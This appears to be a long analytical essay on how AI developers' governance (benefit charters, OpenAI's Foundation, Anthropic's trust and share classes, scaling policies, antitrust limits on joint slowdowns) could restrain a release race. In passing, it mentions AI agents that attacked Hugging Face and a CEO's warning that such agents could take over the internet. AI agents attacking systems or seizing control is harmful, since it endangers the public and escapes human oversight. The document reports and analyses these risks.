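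Researchers know more about whether investors will fund benefit corporations than about how these companies behave. Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon (2021), in *The Future or Fancy?*, found that venture capital funds put about $2.5 billion into nearly 300 benefit corporations between 2013 and 2019. Most of the investors were conventional, profit-seeking funds, though the investments tended to be small and early-stage. This is good evidence that the form does not deter investors in general, but it cannot show that the form never makes fundraising harder, because founders who expected trouble raising money would have avoided it and the sample excludes companies that found no backers.

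Shareholder votes also suggest that companies that adopt the benefit-corporation form are unlikely to be typical. At Veeva, about 99% of votes supported the conversion that management proposed. When activists proposed conversion at other large companies in 2021, most of the proposals won less than 5% of votes. Investors seem willing to accept the form from managers they already trust.

The evidence on valuation is thin because there are too few listed benefit corporations for a reliable comparison, and they range from a trillion-dollar AI developer to an eyewear retailer. Simon Parker and colleagues (2019) followed 249 North American companies with B Corp certification and found that their growth slowed temporarily after certification, especially at small and young companies. Certification takes managers' time in a way that a charter amendment does not, so the result may not apply to the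 legal form.

J. Haskell Murray (2015) checked 100 benefit corporations in states that required public reports and found that fewer than one in ten had complied. Most were small and new, and may not have known about the rule. Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon (2021) read the charters of the few benefit corporations then listed on stock exchanges and found most of their purposes too vague to constrain anyone. They concluded that the form alone was unlikely to change what a company does.

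Anthropic offers the best-documented claim that a benefit corporation gave up profit for its stated purpose. Its founders told investors that they had withheld their most capable model until its safeguards were good enough, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors" (quoted in Gadinis 2026, *Berkeley Law professor*). Anthropic has also pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public-benefit fund, and 5% would be worth $50 billion if the company were valued at $1 trillion. An ordinary board would have had trouble justifying a gift of that size, but it could have justified withholding the model as a way to protect the company's reputation. Google held back LaMDA without a benefit charter, so a company doesn't need one to show that kind of restraint.

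### The argument over Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 made these arguments much less theoretical. The Irish Times (2026), in *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, predicted that the company would spend its first years on the market asking for patience while it burned billions of dollars.

Defenders of the form think it also has practical advantages outside litigation. Farrell Fritz suggests that it helps a company attract staff who share its values and earn the trust of customers and regulators. It may also deter hostile buyers and activist investors, because any directors they installed would still have to balance shareholders' interests with other interests. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues expect the July ruling to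 give boards "significant protection and flexibility", though they advise companies, which want that flexibility.

Hiring is probably the most important of these advantages in the release race, since a developer depends on a small number of researchers. But the charter's effect is hard to separate from everything else that attracts them. People who joined Anthropic because they cared about safety also joined founders with a record of caring about it, and received shares that have made many of them rich.

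Gadinis thinks Anthropic's caution also fits its business. It sells mainly to banks, insurers and drug companies, which pay for predictability. xAI relies heavily on advertising, so it gains from a chatbot that keeps people talking. SpaceX's prospectus described Grok's "Unhinged" voice mode as a way to give users more control. If he is right, much of Anthropic's motive for caution comes from its customers rather than its charter. Their influence would be weakest over dangers to third parties, which the charter is supposed to cover.

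Critics worry most about vagueness. Latsonas finds it hard to see how a duty to "humanity" can bind anyone. Greg Curtis, who runs a nonprofit that owns most of Patagonia, told him that the form can become "greenwashing completely", since managers can cite whichever of several aims suits them and then report on their own success. Curtis's criticism is somewhat persuasive because Patagonia is among the form's best-known successes. Latsonas also wrote that Delaware's courts had not defined the required balance. He overlooked the ruling a month earlier, but his point largely holds because Cook never had to define a proper balance.

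Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic's rapid growth has so far made restraint relatively affordable. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR he expects that if the company makes safety decisions that hurt profits, "the stock price will react" and investors will press it to change course. Amodei promised at the listing that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to make its systems safe and would not give in to business pressure. His promise goes further than the charter, which would allow the directors to give in to that pressure.

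The balancing duty applies to the board, so it may not cover every release. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen no explicit requirement for Anthropic's management to leave release decisions to its directors. If executives approve a launch without board discussion, a shareholder may struggle to find a balancing decision to challenge.

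## Trusts, foundations and founder shares that guard a mission

A benefit charter leaves the balance between safety and profit to the directors, so much depends on who can choose and dismiss them. Shareholders have that power at most companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic have given much of it to a mission guardian, meaning a trust, foundation or other body with power over a company to protect its stated purpose. OpenAI's guardian can halt a release, while Anthropic's has to work through directors, including one it cannot appoint or remove alone.

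### What makes a guardian strong

The strength of a guardian depends mainly on five questions:

- Whom can it appoint and remove? If it picks one director out of seven, the others can outvote that person.
- What can it veto? Replacing directors takes weeks, while a veto over a release works the same day.
- What must the company tell it? A guardian that hears about a model after the launch has nothing left to stop.
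- Who pays it, and would it gain from a launch?
- Who can remove it or change its powers?

The last question is the hardest for founders to settle, because they have to decide how much to trust people they may never meet to judge technology that does not exist yet.

### DeepMind's attempt inside Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014 for a reported £400 million and agreed to set up an ethics board, whose members it never named. After the sale, DeepMind's founders negotiated for years for a separate legal structure, closer to that of a non-profit, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021.

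DeepMind's founders had little bargaining power because the company had been losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year and Google paid for its researchers and computers. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI team to build models faster. Founders who want a guardian for their company's mission have a much better chance of getting one before the company has an owner who would lose power to it.

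### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On paper, OpenAI's non-profit board had very strong powers to guard the company's mission. It controlled the for-profit company, chose its own successors and owed its duty to humanity, and investors had no vote. On November 17, 2023, four of its six members dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the outsiders Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

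The directors gave the public no examples, which probably hurt them. Employees who might have backed a decision about safety could not tell whether safety was the reason. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave, and Altman returned after four days.

Stokel-Walker recounts that an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than a concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal. The episode is therefore only indirect evidence of what would happen if a guardian blocked a dangerous model. It is better evidence that a guardian can lack the information it needs to act. Toner later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A board in that position could not have delayed the product, even though it had the power to dismiss the chief executive.

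### What the attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its non-profit give up control of the business in exchange for shares. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed those of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, not to object. It dropped the plan in May 2025 and agreed to conditions before it reorganised that October.

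California's memorandum of understanding confirms that the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, and that its Safety and Security Committee can halt releases and order changes to safety procedures. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined in September 2026, also sits only on that board and attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. He was previously one of Anthropic's first trustees.

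Many of the Foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board, so they largely supervise themselves. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". But she thinks the conditions are stronger than those in earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mostly handing out grants.

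The Foundation also has money at stake. At the $500 billion valuation of October 2025, its 26% holding was worth $130 billion. A delay that cut OpenAI's value by 5% would cost the Foundation $6.5 billion that it could otherwise give away. A director who cares only about charity might therefore hesitate to order a delay.

### What critics say the public lost

Critics of the reorganisation, including the campaigners at Not For Private Gain, object most to the end of the cap on investors' profits. Under the old structure, the first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, later investors had lower caps, and everything above the caps belonged to the non-profit. If the caps had added up to $1 trillion and OpenAI eventually paid out $5 trillion, the non-profit would have received $4 trillion. With 26% of the shares, it would instead receive $1.3 trillion, although it also holds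 a warrant that could bring it more shares if OpenAI's value rises more than tenfold.

The cap on investors' returns mattered for the race as well as for charity. In Gan's model, developers hurry partly because of the prize for winning, and a cap is one of the few governance tools that directly makes that prize smaller for investors. OpenAI may well be right that the cap made it too hard to raise capital, but if so, the cap was starting to restrain the company when OpenAI removed it.

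Critics also regret that the mission now comes first only on matters of safety and security. A decision to automate other companies' work faster, for example, would probably fall under the ordinary balancing duty.

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and donated tens of millions of dollars to it, sued over its move away from being a pure charity. In May 2026 a jury found that he had brought his claims too late, so the verdict settled very little about whether OpenAI had kept to its original purpose. The case shows how few people can hold a non-profit to its mission. Customers and the general public normally have no right to sue, and a donor who has that right can lose it by waiting. Enforcement then falls to the attorneys general, who are elected officials with many other duties.

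### Anthropic's trust before the listing

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. The trust would have five trustees and gain the right to elect directors in stages, reaching a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic also allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

By February 2026 the trust had the right to fill four of the seven board seats, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). In April it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. A month later another of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned, and the trust had not replaced him by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left the board with three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter in force at the time,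 the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke any tie. The trust had gone months without the board majority it was entitled to, apparently because it had not filled the vacancy.

The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after giving notice to the board's nominating committee. They serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. In late 2026 there were four:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
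- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Anthropic describes the trust as an independent body, but trustees are less independent if they might want a job at the company. There is no sign that Cuéllar was lenient with the company as a trustee.

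Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. None of the four trustees made their name in AI research. They may resist pressure better than specialists would, and Bernanke in particular has made unpopular decisions, but they will depend more on others to tell them how dangerous a model is.

### Five classes of shares

Before listing, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a new class of stock that would give its seven co-founders voting control, as reported in The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The company now has five classes of stock.

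| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects most of the board, and nothing else |
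| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. The Class F share always carries 50.1% of this vote, so selling more stock to the public does not weaken the founders' control. According to Lichtenberg, they could give away 98% of their shares and keep control. Each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $21 billion at the closing price on November 20. Founders who keep their pledge to donate 80% will have less money tied to the share price but the same number of votes.

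A majority of the seven founders must agree on how to cast the Class F share's votes. Otherwise, those votes split in the same proportions as Class A's. Suppose three founders back one candidate for the board, three back another and one abstains. If Class A holders divide 80 to 20, the Class F votes do too, and outside investors may in effect decide the election. The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in the founders' company.

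Class N shares keep Anthropic's largest suppliers out of its elections. Just after the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of Class N shares in a private sale alongside the public one. Some of these suppliers still have influence through contracts that determine when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier had used such terms to pressure the company.

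### The seventh director

The trust elects three of Anthropic's seven directors by itself, and the general vote, which the founders control, elects another three. According to Ortutay, the trust nominates the seventh, but can neither appoint nor remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee. News reports usually say that the trust elects four directors, which is roughly right but overstates its power.

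The founders will probably control that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is exempt because it counts as a controlled company. It has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). She is a co-founder and the chief executive's sister. So the trust can be sure of only three of the seven votes. It has a majority only if it and the founders have agreed on a seventh director and that director still sides with the trust when it matters.

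The trust also has little power outside elections. A Wall Street Journal article, translated in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), said the trust could block important decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the prospectus Anthropic filed four days later denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if the trust blocks decisions through directors. Under the charter in force before the listing, the company had to warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. An ordinary product launch is not among the examples. The notice, loops presumes, was meant to give the trust time to act through its directors.

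### Who can override or end the trust

Earlier accounts of Anthropic often said that 85% of shareholders could remove the trust's powers. At that threshold, anyone who could gather a little over 15% of the votes could protect the trustees. The 85% figure comes from an old charter and is no longer reliable. That charter allowed changes to the trust once a vote reached a "Transfer Approval Threshold", which is the subject of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*.

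By October 2026, loops could find nothing in the charter that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trustees' consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of stock. loops concluded that any way of dissolving the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

Anthropic then rewrote its charter for the listing. After reading the new prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. The employees' Class E shares seem to exist for limited but important votes of this kind. On his reading, outside investors cannot remove the trust, but the people who work at Anthropic can. This makes sense if impatient shareholders are the main threat to the mission, but it offers much less protection if the staff are the ones in a hurry.

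Once most of the founders have gone, the Class F share will lapse and the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so outside investors could not quickly replace the directors they elect. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. If someone with no commitment to the mission got hold of the trust's share, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, according to KSL.

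### What Anthropic told its investors

On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic calls its governance "novel" and refers buyers to a separate set of risk factors about it. The founders also told investors about the revenue they had given up by withholding a model, so shareholders who lose money from a later delay will find it hard to argue that they had no warning.

Such a warning protects a cautious board but does not commit the company to caution. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger from AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, because Anthropic wanted to sound as normal as possible to investors.

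### How the two guardians compare

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directors it can appoint | All of them | Three, and a fourth with a committee's consent |
| Power over a release | Its safety committee can order a halt | None directly |
| Information | The committee can ask for data and has delayed models while waiting for it | Notice of certain major steps, under the charter before the listing |
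| Financial interest | Owns 26% of the company | None |
| Who chooses its members | Its own board | The existing trustees |
| Outside check on it | Attorneys general | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

The OpenAI Foundation has more power over OpenAI than the Long-Term Benefit Trust has over Anthropic, so if both were equally worried about a model, the Foundation would be in a much better position to stop it. But the Foundation shares directors with the company and owns a large stake in it, which makes it less likely to want to stop a model and gives it more reason than the Trust to misuse its power.

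### Ben & Jerry's and the problem of removal

The law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author Reiter see a dilemma, which they call "Ben and Jerry's risk", in all such arrangements. A guardian whom nobody can remove may destroy much of the company's value and provoke a long conflict with its owners, but one whom the owners can remove may not resist them when it matters.

The name comes from Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Under the sale agreement, Ben & Jerry's kept an independent board with authority over its social mission, and that board chose its own successors. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the occupied territories. Several American states responded by pulling their pension money out of Unilever. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling in the settlements,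 and Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever. They settled, but were back in court two years later over statements about Gaza. In December 2025 the brand's new owner, Magnum, announced rules on directors' terms that barred the board's long-serving chair from staying.

The guardian of Ben & Jerry's mission caused years of trouble without getting its way. Ben & Jerry's was also only a small part of Unilever's business, whereas a guardian at an AI developer may decide on nearly everything the company sells. During the November 2023 crisis, OpenAI's staff wrote that the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Investors who take such a statement seriously will pay less for the shares. If they see a 10% chance that a guardian will one day block a launch worth $200 billion, they will value the company at $20 billion less today.

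That loss of value may be justified. In the example of a delay purely for humanity's sake, shareholders lost money because the danger fell mainly on others, and a guardian exists to accept such losses. "Destroying value" in Fried and Reiter's sense can mean giving up only what shareholders would have gained by endangering everybody else. Their argument is stronger against a guardian with a vague mission. Ben & Jerry's directors could attach the brand to almost any political cause, while a committee that may only delay unsafe models has fewer ways to start a dispute.

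Buyers can also learn about the guardian before they pay. Unilever signed the agreement it later regretted, and Anthropic's investors had the prospectus. Anthropic's record share sale suggests that these investors did not demand a large discount, though they may have assumed that the trust would never do anything expensive.

A charter could also make a guardian removable, but slowly, by letting a supermajority of shareholders dismiss it with a year's notice. Shareholders could not then remove the guardian in time to overturn a six-month delay, but they could remove one that had lost its judgment before it ruined the company for good. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have such a rule.

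Denmark, where foundations control some of the biggest companies, has the longest experience with guardians that owners cannot remove. Steen Thomsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that these companies replace their managers less often, borrow less and survive longer than others. Founders tend to leave a company to a foundation only after it has succeeded, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that permanent guardians usually destroy value.

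Danish foundations do not necessarily slow companies down, however. In October 2025 the foundation that controls Novo Nordisk, the maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, forced out the chair and six other directors. It thought they had responded too slowly to changes in the American market, where a rival was overtaking the company. The foundation was free to be patient but decided that the company needed to move faster. Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's Foundation could decide the same in a close race.

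### If OpenAI's committee ordered a halt

Suppose OpenAI has finished a model that can find and exploit software flaws, and the safety committee orders a six-month halt. Staff and investors want the model released next week.

The committee has the advantage at first, because management has to obey it and no one has to replace a director or win a shareholder vote. Executives might claim that the matter falls outside safety and security, but that would be hard to argue for a model that breaks into computers.

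They would therefore put pressure on the people. Employees might threaten to leave, and investors might refuse to finance the next model, a serious threat to a company that is not yet listed. The committee belongs to the Foundation, so the Foundation's board could presumably replace its members, and many of the board's directors would also be hearing about lost customers at the company's own meetings. The attorneys general are the main reason to expect the board not to do this, because replacing the committee to release the model would invite California to enforce the memorandum. But an attorney general can do little about committee members who are worn down by the pressure and decide that three months is enough.

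The committee would probably do better than the board of 2023. Altman would still be chief executive, so the staff would have no popular leader to bring back. The reason for the halt would also be specific, and some of the staff would agree with it. Researchers who quit over a six-month delay might need nearly that long to get a comparable model working elsewhere. A halt of a few months would therefore probably last. An open-ended one would be much harder to sustain after a rival had launched something similar, because the Foundation's directors would have more reason each week to think that the halt protected nobody.

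### If Anthropic's trustees wanted one

Anthropic's trustees would first have to find out about the model. If nobody had to notify them, they would depend on the directors, especially those on the board's safety and risk committee. In October 2026 the committee's members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust fills both their seats, so the trustees would probably hear about a serious warning if the committee did.

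They could then advise management to wait. If management declined, they could ask the board to stop the launch. If the trust's three directors agreed and the other three did not, the seventh would decide. The trust could replace any of its own three who refused, but it would need the nominating committee's consent to replace the seventh. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority". Replacing a director would also take time, and the model might be released before then.

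The outcome depends mostly on the founders. If they wanted to launch, they would have three directors, strong influence over the seventh and, with the staff on their side, apparently the power to overrule the trust. The staff's estimated $232 billion of equity averages about $44 million per person, so a 5% fall in the share price would cost someone with an average holding $2.2 million. Many of the staff joined because they cared about safety and might side with the trustees anyway. In this scenario, though, the staff want the model released, and the trustees would very likely lose.

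If the founders agreed with the trustees, the launch would almost certainly stop. Outside shareholders could sell their shares but could not win a vote, and Amazon and Google could not vote at all. Anthropic could also afford to wait, since it expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, according to Zinner, and about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fell due in the year after September 2026. But founders united against the launch could have stopped it without a trust. The trust would matter most after the founders had left, or if they were divided, since a few determined directors could then decide the outcome.

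## Conditional promises, agreements among rivals and binding rules

If Anthropic's founders and trustees agreed to hold back a model, OpenAI and Google could still release theirs. Besides waiting alone, a cautious company can promise to wait if its rivals do, agree with them to slow down together, or ask governments to require all companies to wait.

| Form of restraint | What a board can promise | Why others might believe it |
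| --- | --- | --- |
| One company waits alone | Whatever its owners and staff will tolerate | Outsiders can inspect the company, or it has already paid the cost |
| One company waits if its rivals do | A delay under stated conditions | Somebody other than the chief executive checks the conditions |
| Rivals agree to wait | To keep the pact, if the pact is legal | Each can see the others' progress and respond to cheating |
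| A law makes everyone wait | To support the law and then obey it | A regulator can inspect and punish |

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In 2018, OpenAI made the industry's most generous conditional promise in its charter, a statement of principles separate from the company's legal charter. It pledged to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

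A company that kept this promise would stop competing just when the race was most dangerous. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, and rivals and customers have no obvious way to enforce the pledge. OpenAI has never publicly said that another project qualifies, and it is unclear whether the company still considers itself bound. OpenAI could leave the race on its own, but if it negotiated its exit with the rival it planned to help, a court might see the agreement as two competitors dividing a market.

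OpenAI has made another promise, which depends on how dangerous its models are rather than on what rivals do. It pledged that if a model reached the "critical" risk level in its safety policy, it would pause development until it had better controls. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, several outside experts thought OpenAI might have crossed that threshold. Whether it had was again OpenAI's own decision, and the company did not confirm it, though it did shut down the research prototype involved and restrict access to it.

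### How Anthropic rewrote its stopping rule

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in the original 2023 version, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. This commitment did not depend on what rivals did.

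On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which separates the safety work the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it would not commit to following alone. Anthropic kept some promises that depend on competitors. These concern "highly capable" models, which at the time meant models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

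| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' safety, and delay until it does |
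| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out a close race against a careless rival, the case that worries people most. Anthropic has made no promise to delay in that situation. The evidence requirements also reduce Anthropic's obligations when it knows less about its competitors.

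Anthropic said it made the change because the danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others went ahead, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

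Gan's model only partly supports this argument. In the model, one developer's restraint reduces the danger much less than a common rule does, but it still helps, and rivals slow down a little rather than speeding up. Gan warns that rivals might respond differently if the prize were structured differently. Anthropic's point about safety research is harder to test, because it assumes that the value of a careful leader's research outweighs the danger the leader adds by staying ahead.

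The old promise was probably never as firm as it sounded, because Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. A weaker promise that the company intends to keep may be more useful to rivals than a strong one that it will drop under pressure. But rivals also learned from the February revision that Anthropic would rewrite its stopping rule before the rule began to hurt its business.

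The new policy did give the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust a larger role. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve Anthropic's risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. If the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report too. This comes close to giving the trustees a veto when competitive pressure is strongest. But the board can change the policy after only consulting the trustees.

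### What followed when Anthropic met its threshold

By November 2026 the policy was in version 3.4, which still included commitments related to competitors. It also set a threshold for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects AI progress at twice the baseline pace, automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend seems likely to bring greater acceleration.

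As its share sale approached, Anthropic told investors on November 2 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. On November 10 it told them that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom. The risk of expensive lawsuits for misleading share buyers may have prompted more candour than the voluntary policy did.

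METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that Dario Amodei was calling for a slowdown at the time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it had not yet done so. METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, just short of the doubling. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was then low.

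When Anthropic met the threshold, its policy called for more ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and outside review of its risk reports, but did not oblige it to stop. Its promise to delay when clearly in the lead was also unlikely to apply. Amodei had written in September that AI was starting to speed up AI research across the industry, so Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up.

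A stopping rule also depends on noticing the danger in time. Anthropic admitted to investors that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened. Outside evaluators can help, but Anthropic kept METR from publishing some evidence, including forecasts for future models, because the evidence could help other developers move faster. The information that would best reassure a rival may therefore also help it catch up.

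### Anthropic's two-week wait

Anthropic went a little further on November 30. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. It is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

This is more than the share prospectus had led investors to expect. Mowshowitz had read the October filing as ruling out any pacing by Anthropic alone, apart from hosting evaluators. Investors did not seem to mind. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that the shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, to $98.85, after dipping below their $83 offer price the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, and investors may have thought the delays too short to matter.

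In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström wrote that the inadequacy of the offer nearly left him speechless. He assumed that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a far more dangerous system, in which case the waits would add up to 12 weeks.

The length of the wait matters. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 120 days, and each does research twice as fast as the one before. With no wait, the developer would get 240 days' worth of the old model's research done before the next model arrived. If the old model kept working during a 14-day wait, the total would fall by 6%, to 226 days' worth. A 75-day wait, in the middle of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, would cut it by 31%, to 165 days' worth.

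### From a petition to a lawsuit

The industry's public discussion of joint restraint became serious in the summer of 2026. Axios reports that in June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. The "Pacing the Frontier" petition followed in late July. Its signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. The petition asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools a slowdown would need, such as ways to verify compliance, but it did not yet ask any company to slow down.

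Amodei went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents behaving like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

- Each developer gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks.
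- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators alone and has since begun working with them. Amodei said some forms of coordination among developers were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the proposals the same day. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, presented their responses as a sign that the call was gaining support. Six days after the essay, four people who pay for chatbot subscriptions sued the companies, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. They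 say these subscribers will get less for their money if rivals agree to improve their products more slowly, but they do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

The subscribers will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, rather than similar public statements, and that the agreement harmed subscribers. METR's finding that Anthropic had sped up makes the harm harder to show. But the suit may deter a pact even if it fails, because a board considering one now knows how quickly somebody will sue.

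### Why a pact to slow down may be illegal

American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to agreements among rivals to produce less, and anyone harmed by one can claim three times their losses. An agreement to train models more slowly looks much like an agreement to produce less.

Rivals who agree not to compete have a weak legal defence if they rely on their good motives. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to compete on price, which the society said would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings. The court refused to weigh that argument because Congress had already decided that competition was in the public interest. European regulators have also punished agreements over technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler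 not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An AI developer defending a safety agreement with its rivals could fairly reply that the carmakers' agreement made the public less safe, but the 1978 ruling would still be an obstacle in an American court.

American courts generally protect rivals' joint lobbying, even for rules that would hurt competitors. The July petition therefore carried far less legal risk than a private promise to follow its principles would have.

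Felstead lists several ways developers could cooperate on safety. The legal ratings below are rough judgements based on how courts treat limits on output and exchanges of sensitive information.

| Cooperation | Legal risk | Likely effect on the pace of the race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 | Low | Small, unless a model fails |
| Telling one another about accidents and near misses | Low, if reports leave out commercial plans | Small |
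| Setting technical safety standards | Low to moderate, since a standard can shut out newcomers | Small to moderate |
| Pooling computing power for safety work | Moderate | Small |
| Pausing together when a model crosses a danger threshold | High | Large |

The legally safest forms of cooperation therefore do the least to slow the race. They could still help with a later slowdown, since developers that already test one another's models would find it easier to verify that the others had paused.

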